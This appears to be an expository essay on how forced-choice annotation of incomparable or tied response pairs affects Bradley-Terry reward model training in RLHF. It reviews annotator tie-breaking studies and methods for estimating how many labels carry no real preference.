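# Forced Choices Between Incomparable Responses and Their Effects on Reward Model Training

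## How a reward model learns from forced choices

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. AI developers fit it to human judgements and then use its scores to train a language-model assistant. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements are mostly comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it (together called a preference pair) and says which response is better. In a forced choice, the annotator must name one of the two and cannot declare a tie or abstain. Sometimes neither response is better, but the annotator still has to name one, and the dataset does not distinguish that label from one that reflects a firm preference.

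### Why developers collect pairs

Developers use human preferences for tasks where, unlike in arithmetic, a program cannot check the answer. For example, no program can test whether a story is engaging, but people can say which of two stories they like more. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use the example of an engaging story in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to explain why they collected a public dataset of over 40,000 labelled pairs. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes much of the success of preference data to the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

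People are asked to choose between responses rather than give each a mark out of ten, mainly because they give such marks inconsistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had this problem in early experiments, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. However, a comparison is only relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen response may be wrong if the other one was worse.

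The early form of the method did not force a choice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers split the training label evenly between clips judged equally good and left out pairs that people could not compare.

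Later datasets often dropped both options. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with an assistant, pick one of two replies at each turn, and rate the strength of their preference on a scale with no midpoint. The researchers discarded comparisons at the weakest strength and treated all the others as wins of equal weight. HelpSteer3 annotators chose from six graded answers with no tie, although they could mark that neither response was valid. A tie can appear in that dataset only when annotators' slight preferences in opposite directions average out, and Wang and colleagues did not train their reward models on those pairs.

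### From labels to scores

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in ranking sports teams. It assumes that the chance of one response being preferred depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the scores is the reward margin. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

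For each pair, the reward model scores both responses, and the training code subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's to get the margin m. The loss for the pair is −log σ(m). The optimiser adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which it can do only by raising the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones.

| Size of the margin | Predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label disagrees |
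| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states the formula's assumptions about annotators. Every response has a true, fixed utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with some personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a margin of 0 describes a pair on which annotators split evenly, so the formula can represent "no preference" even though a forced label cannot.

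This would not matter much with enough labels per pair. If a hundred annotators judged the same two responses and split fifty-fifty, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves more generally that minimising the loss recovers the true preference rates whenever some set of scores can represent them, and otherwise gives the closest fit that scores allow. But this result concerns the whole distribution of labels, and real datasets contain few labels per pair. Sun and colleagues note that a response in reward-model data is typically compared with only one other response, and only once. A single label cannot show an even split, so the model has to learn one from similar pairs.

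*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard way to train an assistant on a reward model's scores. The researchers first fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations by human labellers. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs and trained a reward model on them. Finally, the assistant wrote responses to new prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the assistant's starting behaviour.

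Both the sign and the size of a margin matter in that last step. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to this penalised problem. In that solution, the ideal assistant's odds of writing A rather than B are its old odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 1, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by nearly 500 million. Actual training may not reach that optimum, but a margin that implies more agreement than annotators show still pushes the assistant further than the labels justify.

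Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the same loss to the assistant itself instead of training a separate reward model. The implicit reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the assistant's current probability of writing it to its probability before DPO training. Because the loss is the same, findings about it partly apply to DPO, but findings that depend on a separate model scoring new responses may not.

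### Four cases behind one label

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a tenancy agreement. Summary A is accurate but omits the notice period. Summary B is complete but misstates the deposit. The annotator has to pick one and picks B. The dataset records B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one, and training will raise B's score relative to A's. At least four different situations could have produced that record.

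The annotator may have judged the summaries equally good, perhaps because each flaw would make the tenant recheck the contract once, for about a minute. Such ties are fairly common when people can report them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers.

The pair may also be incomparable. If A is more accurate, B is more complete, and the annotator has no instructions for weighing accuracy against completeness, neither summary is better, but they are not equally good either. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities a reward model has to compress into one number. An annotator who must give one overall verdict has to combine these qualities too. Ouyang and colleagues anticipated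 a version of this problem in the instructions for their final evaluations. When two outputs were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labellers were to rank lower the one more likely to hurt the user, and to mark a tie if the task did not make clear which one that was. A labeller who could not rank an incomparable pair would therefore have recorded it as a tie.

Divided annotators each have a clear preference, but their preferences conflict. A tenant who plans to move out in spring wants the notice period and picks B. Someone about to sign wants the right deposit and picks A. The label in the dataset depends on who happened to get the task. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) manually sorted disagreements in two human-labelled datasets by cause. Factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt played a part in over 75%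 of them. In one example, the prompt asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and annotators disagree about whether a 356-word response or a 53-word response is better. Each label on such a pair accurately records one person's preference, but the annotators have no shared preference that a single score could represent.

Finally, the annotator may have made a mistake. If the user had written that they were about to transfer the deposit, the wrong figure would make B clearly worse, and an annotator who picked B probably never checked the figure against the contract. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They report that workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Christiano and colleagues included in their model a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because they expected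 people to make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is far better.

Repeating the question is only of limited help in telling these cases apart. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. Across 75 comparisons, they favoured the same response 68% of the time. In the other 32%, one of the two answers may have been a mistake, but people with a weak preference or none would also be expected to switch sometimes, so this figure is not an error rate.

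### Telling a tie from an incomparable pair

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to test whether two options are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Similarly, correcting a typo in summary A produces a better summary, A+. If A and B were equal, A+ would also be better than B. So if the annotator notices the correction and still cannot rank A+ above B, A and B were not equal. (The encyclopedia calls such options "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower class.) Some philosophers object that the options do have a ranking and we merely lack the knowledge to see it. Ruth Chang, who named the argument, thinks it may reveal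 a fourth relation, being "on a par", beside better, worse and equal. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, objects that it cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better". The ignorance objection matters most for training a reward model, because an annotator who lacks knowledge may be missing a real winner. With parity or vagueness, there is still no definite winner for the label to record.

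The Bradley-Terry model can represent a tie by setting r_A equal to r_B, but it may not be able to represent an incomparable pair. Suppose annotators choose at random between A and B, and also between A+ and B, but 95% of them prefer A+ to A. Matching the 95% requires A+ to score about 2.9 higher than A, while matching the two even splits requires both to score the same as B, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. If the three comparisons are equally common, the scores with the lowest loss put B midway between A and A+. The model then predicts that A+ beats B 66% of the time and that B beats A 66% of the time, although annotators had no preference in either case. It also predicts that A+ beats A 79% of the time instead of 95%.

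That calculation assumes that annotators without a preference choose at random and the dataset has enough labels for the randomness to average out. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for the tenancy summaries, where a single annotator who had no preference picked B, possibly out of a habit of choosing the more complete text.

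## How annotators settle pairs they cannot rank

An annotator who cannot rank the two tenancy summaries may pick one at random, which makes the forced label a coin flip, or use a tie-breaker, meaning a feature that settles the choice when the annotator has no preference on the merits. The tie-breaker could be greater length, neater formatting, a more confident tone or appearing first on the screen. Tie-breakers matter most when many annotators share the same one, because their labels then favor that feature across thousands of pairs, and a reward model can learn to favor it too.

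Suppose annotators have no preference between the two responses in a pair. If they choose by coin flip, two annotators will agree 50% of the time. If each independently picks the longer response 80% of the time, they will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement well above chance therefore does not prove that anyone preferred the winner on its merits.

Annotators can each be consistent without producing this effect. If half of them always pick the longer response and half always pick the shorter one, length does not predict which response is chosen across the dataset.

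An annotator who cannot rank two responses may choose by their position on the screen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. An annotator with this habit is following a consistent rule, but if the labelling software places responses left or right at random, the labels are still random for training purposes, because the reward model receives only the text and not the layout.

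### Choices between equally valued options

In the early 1970s, most theories of choice, like the Bradley-Terry model, predicted that people would be equally likely to choose either of two options of equal worth. The psychologist Paul Slovic expected people to pick the option that was better on the more important attribute, because that rule is easy to apply and to justify. *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974), which became a journal article in 1975, describes four experiments on the question.

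In the first, 41 students filled in a missing statistic so that two baseball players, one with a better batting average and one with more home runs, were of equal value to their teams. They did the same for two teams, one with a better record against the league's first-place team and one with a better record against its last-place team. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, they ranked sets of four players and sets of four teams that included the matched pairs. Slovic considered batting average and the record against the first-place team the more important attributes.

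| Ranking in the two sessions | Players | Teams | Expected from coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option better on the more important attribute ahead both times | 22 | 26 | 10.25 |
| A different option ahead each time | 13 | 10 | 20.5 |
| Other option ahead both times | 6 | 5 | 10.25 |

The second experiment used 101 students and ten kinds of pairs, including job applicants, car tyres and gift packages of cash and coupons. This time the students themselves rated which attribute mattered more, and they chose the option that was better on that attribute 78% of the time, ranging from 64% for athletes to 88% for gift packages. A week later, 80% gave the same answer, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. The 78% measures how consistently individuals chose according to their own ratings. Annotators who disagree about which attribute matters more would favor the same response less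 often.

One objection is that the students matched the options badly. If they gave the important attribute too little weight when filling in the missing number, they later chose the option they actually thought was better. Slovic tried to avoid this problem by telling people that two options were equal. Eleven staff members at the Oregon Research Institute imagined hiring one of two typists, one faster and one neater, whose advantages exactly offset each other. Ten picked the neater typist. In follow-up interviews with six more employees, five did the same, and the sixth refused to choose and suggested flipping a coin. I don't think this fully answers the objection, since people can be told that two options are equal without accepting it.

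In the interview printed in the report, the typist kept giving the neater candidate further advantages, such as more imagination, until the two were no longer equal.

Some people choose at random. In the remaining experiment, nine smokers chose between bundles of cigarettes and money that they had earlier valued equally. Two showed no consistent pattern, and one of them later said he had been choosing randomly. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which participants could let a randomising device choose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds. Half of them did so more than once, and about a third of that half were always willing to pay a little for it.

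Slovic's participants saw each option's two attributes spelled out, whereas annotators have to notice the qualities of an AI response before weighing them. If the result carries over, annotators who care more about accuracy than completeness would mostly pick tenancy summary A, even if they think the two summaries are equally good overall. Accuracy does make a response better, so it is not a spurious feature, which would predict labels without improving the response. But the labels would still push A's score above B's, even though annotators saw no overall difference.

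### What changes when people must choose

People often start without a ranking in mind, and Dhar (1997) notes that being forced to choose may make them work out their preferences. Removing a neutral answer also seems to strengthen the habit that Slovic found. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six consumer studies in which people without a neutral answer favoured whatever was better on the more important attribute. Removing the neutral answer affected judgements of options with strong good and bad features more than judgements of options that were average throughout. The tenancy summaries are of the first kind, since each has a clear strength and a clear flaw.

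Forcing people to choose can also make their choices less consistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues analysed the choices of 282 people who picked from sets of two to five headsets. One group had to choose every time, and the other could put off the decision at a small cost. In the forced group, 57% never contradicted themselves, for example by picking headset X when Y was available and later Y when X was available. The share was 71% in the group that could put off the decision. The gap was widest among people who scored high on a questionnaire about indecisiveness (47% against 78%), and almost absent among low scorers (70% against 72%).

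That comparison favors the second group, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After the researchers subtracted the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent, the 14-point gap shrank to about 4 points. A third experiment, with lotteries, found no overall difference. The evidence that forcing a choice makes people inconsistent is therefore modest, and it mostly concerns people who find decisions hard.

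Choices between the headsets may have been less orderly than choices between Slovic's pairs because the headsets had no obvious most important attribute. Consistent with this explanation, Slovic's students followed the rule less often when they rated the two attributes as nearly equal in importance. Annotators facing incomparable responses may therefore share a tie-breaker when one quality clearly matters most, but choose more nearly at random when the qualities matter about equally.

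Both ties and incomparable pairs occur in choice experiments. Gerasimou (2021) found that indifference accounted for up to 19% of comparisons on average, and that 22% of participants were best described by models in which people cannot compare some options. *Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that a no-choice option can alter what people choose even when they do not select it. If so, adding a tie button may also change the labels annotators give to pairs they do not mark as ties.

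### Length and formatting when the content is equal

Slovic's tie-breakers were real merits, but padding does not improve a response. Longer responses often contain more information, so a fair test of whether people favour length itself has to hold the content fixed.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used a language model to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature and could answer "Tie". On average, people slightly disliked the added feature, with a correlation of −0.12 between its presence and their choices. The exception was lists, which the study's reward models strongly preferred and people favoured about as often.

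This is evidence against a general human preference for padding, but we can't infer much from it about forced labels, because people with no preference could declare a tie. We don't know which response they would have picked without that option. The rewrites were also clumsy as well as long. One turned ten plain words about exercise into 41 laboured ones, which a reader could reasonably mark down. A direct test would use less clumsy rewrites, remove the tie option and count how often the longer response won. It would also need to cover confident tone, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test.

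In ordinary training data, formatted responses tend to be chosen over unformatted ones. The researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train their reward models. When only one response used list-style formatting, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers did not control for content in these pairs, so some of the lists may have been chosen because they were better answers.

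### Justifying a choice one did not make

Wu tested how firmly annotators hold their choices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Bai and colleagues collected for their helpful and harmless assistant. After some choices, Wu showed participants the selected response alone on a new page and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the other response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

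Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. In 21% of cases, they justified their choice with details from the response they had not chosen. One participant had picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the page showed an answer stating that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Another 34.5% of justifications drew on the response they had picked, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either.

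People can write justifications for choices they never made, so written justifications are evidently a poor check on labels. This does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The justifications that matched the original response suggest that many people remembered their reasons. Others may have noticed the swap and not said so, and 40% of participants showed some form of awareness of the manipulation. Wu also did not ask anyone to choose again, so the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed does not measure how often preferences change.

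Wu used ordinary pairs and did not ask participants how close the two responses were, so the experiment cannot show whether swaps went unnoticed more often when neither response was better. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement could be this low because many pairs had no better response, because annotators disagreed, or because they read carelessly.

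### Whether AI judges do better

Developers often use language models as judges in place of human annotators, and these judges clearly favour longer responses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs across four AI judges, although the summaries also differed in content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) controls for content more closely, using 50 pairs in which one response was a padded version of the other with no new facts. Three AI judges still favoured the padded version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference.

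The most relevant test for forced labels is in *AudioJudge* (2025), which covers models that judge spoken responses. The researchers tested the models on pairs that people had rated as ties but in which one response was longer. Every model favoured the longer one.

Wu tested whether language models hold to their choices. Fifteen models, all from 2024 or 2025, chose between responses and explained why, and Wu then calmly told each one that it had picked the other response. Nine of the models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some of the resistance came from the models rereading their own explanations. When the models had given a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

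Wu classed a model's initial preference as weak whenever the model had picked the response that human annotators rejected. Models accepted the false statement more often in these cases. But a model can strongly favour a response that annotators rejected, so this result does not show that close calls are the easiest to overturn.

### Whether the labels still carry signal

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should establish whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They separate genuine preferences from "non-attitudes", or answers from people with no opinion, and from preferences that people construct on the spot out of whatever seems salient. They also distinguish failures of the task itself, such as misreading.

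Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart, and classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, meaning labels with no preference behind them. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% does not apply to labels in general.

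Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results in one direction and will not simply cancel out. That may be right, but annotators who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which could produce some of this pattern. Both datasets also consist of ratings, and forced comparisons may give different results.

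Defenders of current practice reply that labels can be informative taken together even when individual labels are unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree, writing that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a measurable weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

How far the reply succeeds depends on how annotators without a preference choose. Suppose 40 out of 100 annotators prefer A to B on the merits and the other 60 have no preference. If the 60 flip coins, A gets about 70 votes and wins, as it should. (Random labels may still do harm, since Wu's reward models ranked responses partly by length even after training on pure noise.) If 54 of the 60 pick B because it is longer, A gets only 46 votes and loses. Collecting ten times as many labels would make that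 wrong result look more certain.

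## Estimating how many labels were forced

If a preference dataset contains only forced choices and doesn't record which annotator gave which label, it is impossible to calculate from the labels how many came from annotators who had no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and work out which extra questions to annotators would help.

### What the labels determine

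The researchers model an annotator's real answer about a pair of responses, A and B, as +1 (A is better), −1 (B is better) or 0 (neither). The 0 covers ties, incomparable responses, indecision and refusals to judge. In the model, annotators whose real answer is 0 choose A or B with equal probability if they must pick a winner.

People can also waver, so each annotator has an average answer m, somewhere between −1 and +1. Someone who always prefers A has an m of 1. Someone who prefers A on 80% of occasions and B on the other 20% has an m of 0.6, and someone who never has a preference has an m of 0. Three numbers then describe the pair:

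- μ, the average direction, is the mean of m across annotators.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across annotators. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if half are certain of A and half are certain of B.
- α, the non-binary share, is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator's answer is 0.

The chance that a forced label favours A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in that formula, so even unlimited labels on the pair would reveal only μ. Every combination of α and τ that satisfies two inequalities fits the labels equally well:

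α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Suppose 70% of the labels favour A, which makes μ equal to 0.4. The labels would look the same whether 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, or 40% prefer A, nobody prefers B and the other 60% flip a coin.

The uncertainty is greatest when labels split evenly and μ is 0. At least three very different groups of annotators produce that split:

| Annotators | Forced labels | Same annotator asked twice | With a "no preference" option |
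| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers at random between A and B (τ = 0, α = 0) | 50/50 | Same answer half the time | Nobody uses it |
| Half are certain of A, half of B (τ = 1, α = 0) | 50/50 | Always the same answer | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1) | 50/50 | Same answer half the time | Everybody uses it |

A developer should probably treat these groups differently. Wavering averages out with more labels, convinced annotators on opposite sides may need different assistants, and universal indecision suggests that the pair has no winner for the reward model to learn. But for any two of these groups, a test that uses only the forced labels will misidentify at least one of them at least half the time.

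### Asking again and allowing abstention

The last two columns of the table correspond to the two remedies. The first remedy is to ask the same annotator again. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while one annotator, asked twice and answering afresh each time, gives conflicting answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. The difference between these rates, τ/2, measures persistent disagreement.

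Repeated comparisons give an upper bound on α but not its exact value. Undecided annotators change their answers half the time, so α is at most twice the share of answers that change. It could be lower, because wavering annotators also change their answers half the time.

The other remedy is to let annotators abstain. The share who choose "no preference" is then α, and A's share minus B's share is μ. Abstention does not measure τ, so a developer who wants all three numbers needs both remedies.

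Take the two tenancy summaries, with invented counts. A thousand annotators must pick one, and 550 pick A, so μ is 0.1 and α can be at most 90%. A month later the same annotators judge the pair again, and 250 change their answer. Two different annotators would disagree about 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45), but these annotators disagreed with themselves only 25% of the time. The gap is 24.5 percentage points, so τ is 0.49, and α can be at most 50%.

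Another thousand annotators then see the pair with a "no preference" button. Of these, 400 pick A, 300 pick B and 300 press the button, so α is about 30%. This means roughly 300 of the original thousand labels came from people with no preference, about 150 for each summary. If the same people are undecided every time, their coin flips account for about 150 of the 250 changed answers. The other 100 came from people who had a preference but wavered or made a mistake.

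Letting annotators abstain also requires fewer labels. By Saravanan and colleagues' error bounds, 1,000 answers with an abstain option give α for a pair to within about 4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A thousand forced labels and a thousand repeats guarantee τ only to within about 0.28. These bounds describe the worst case, and typical errors would be smaller.

Both remedies can also estimate averages over a large dataset, where collecting a thousand labels for each pair would be impractical. To estimate the average α, a developer can draw pairs at random and ask one person about each, with a "no preference" button. Estimating the average τ takes at least three labels per pair, two from one annotator and one from another. Neither average describes any particular pair.

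Because each pair of responses has so few labels, estimating μ from them and then squaring it makes τ too low. The error averages 0.25 on an evenly split pair with four labels. Counting disagreements between actual pairs of annotators avoids this error.

Saravanan and colleagues also simulated a developer who must decide whether to average out noise, personalise the assistant or ask annotators a better question. With forced labels alone, the developer's decisions were about as good as chance. Adding repeats identified the divided annotators and adding abstention identified the undecided ones, but separating all three cases required both. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the simulation does not show that real annotators behave this way.

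In some datasets, annotators rated how strong each preference was, which gives an easier clue to how many labels were forced. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same response again in 34 of 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first reported a strong preference. For slight preferences, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%), not far above the 50% expected from random choice. The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are small enough that it could be due to chance.

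### When a tie-breaker looks like a conviction

All of this assumes that undecided annotators choose at random each time. An annotator who always picks the longer response when undecided will give the same answer on every repeat, and so will appear to have a real preference.

Suppose nobody prefers either of two responses, but half the annotators always pick the longer one and half always pick the shorter one. The labels split 50/50, and no one changes their answer when asked again. The repeat formula gives a τ of 1 and a ceiling on α of zero, although the true α is 100%. Slovic's experiments suggest that this worry is realistic. About 20% of his students' choices between supposedly equal options changed after a week, so the ceiling would have been 40%, when it should have been 100% if the options really were equal.

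In a preference task, reversing the order of the responses on the repeat exposes someone who always picks the response on the left, because they would switch responses. It would not expose someone who always picks the longer response, because they would choose the same one both times. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design for ratings of how similar two responses are, and no repeat rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale.

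A tie-breaker that many annotators share causes a further problem, which Saravanan and colleagues cover in an appendix. They replace the fair coin with one that lands on A with probability λ. A's lead in the forced labels (its share minus B's) is then:

lead = μ + (2λ − 1)α

If λ is unknown, we can't work out even μ from the labels, because it can differ from the observed lead by as much as α. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 annotators prefer A, and 54 of the other 60 pick the longer B. There μ is 0.4, α is 0.6 and λ is 0.1, so the observed lead is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.08.

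A developer could use the same formula to measure a shared tie-breaker by showing the same pairs to two similar groups and letting only one of them abstain. In this example, A would lead by 40 points in the group that can abstain and trail by 8 in the other. Dividing the 48-point drop by the 60% who abstained gives B a margin of 0.8 among undecided annotators, so they picked B 90% of the time. To test a whole dataset for a length habit, the developer could compare the longer response's lead in the two groups. If the lead is the same in both, undecided annotators are choosing longer and shorter responses equally often.

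This method assumes that annotators who don't press the button answer as they would have without it. That may not be true, since having the option to abstain can change people's choices even when they don't use it. Some annotators with a slight preference may also press the button to save effort, which would make the estimate of α too high.

### Separating ties from incomparable pairs

A single "no preference" button records ties and incomparable pairs as the same response. Saravanan and colleagues show that the resulting data give only the combined share of the two, and that any division of that total fits the data equally well. Researchers could measure each share by offering two buttons, such as "equally good" and "can't compare".

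The proof assumes that annotators know which of the two applies and press the right button. A developer could check this by giving the small-improvement test to annotators who press "equally good".

Asking the same people twice with an abstain option also shows whether the same annotators abstain each time, and whether frequent abstainers tend to favor one response when they do choose. A high α could come from a few people who abstain on almost everything or from many people who abstain on the same difficult pairs. The second would be better evidence that the pairs themselves lack a winner.

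### Disagreement rates in public datasets

Most dataset owners have neither repeats nor abstentions, though some have labels from several annotators per pair. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by cause in two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs. Four people judged each pair, and they could declare a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from these scores, treating a one-point difference as slight and a larger one as significant.

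"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" calls a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where every answer was a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The paper also measures agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

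The standard public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, but the researchers added them back. Anyone who measures disagreement in the standard release should therefore find less than the researchers did.

The table shows how often each cause appeared in the diverging pairs that the researchers sorted. Many pairs had more than one cause, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

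| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal based on the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |

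Three of the researchers independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The categories are therefore usable, but individual percentages could easily be off by several points.

The 39% and 24% figures are neither estimates of the share of incomparable pairs nor bounds on it. The true share could be lower because divided annotators and mistakes also produce disagreement. Possibly none of the 39% of pairs that diverge are incomparable.

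The true share could also be higher, because annotators without a preference can still agree, especially if they break ties the same way. If four annotators each pick the longer response 80% of the time, they will be unanimous on 41% of pairs, and those pairs will look like clear wins. The definition also leaves out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference, which probably include many incomparable responses.

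The verbosity row illustrates the difficulty. An annotator who picked the shorter response may have valued brevity or may have used length to settle a choice between responses that seemed no different in quality. The recorded preference is the same either way. (The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested often favoured one response strongly on diverging pairs too.)

When annotators can declare ties, much of their disagreement is mild. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas. Two annotators gave the same answer 44% of the time and named opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. If the form had forced a choice and annotators had broken their ties by coin flip, about half of those cases would have become apparent conflicts, adding 23 points to the 10 points of real conflict. The sample was small,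 so the 44% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

### Tie rates where annotators can report them

The tie rate in a similar dataset that allows ties is the closest thing to a ready-made estimate of α. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries and rated 148 of 821 pairs (18%) "about the same". The researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, so a random selection would probably have produced more ties.

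Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a much larger dataset of about 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Users declared a tie in 18.7% of them and pressed a separate "both are bad" button in another 17.0%. Adding the two figures would overstate how often users had no preference, because someone who dislikes both answers may still think one is worse.

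The "both are bad" share also depends on when people voted. For the same two unchanged models, it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the tie rate hardly changed. The extra votes came from people who would previously have picked a winner. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to voters' increasing standards, since it persisted when they followed the same voters and controlled for the type of prompt.

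Other counts from the same site are higher. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–40% of votes were draws in three Arena datasets covering text, web search and images, though this range may include "both are bad" votes. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training on ties, reports a tie rate of 29.4% in an earlier public release of Arena conversations.

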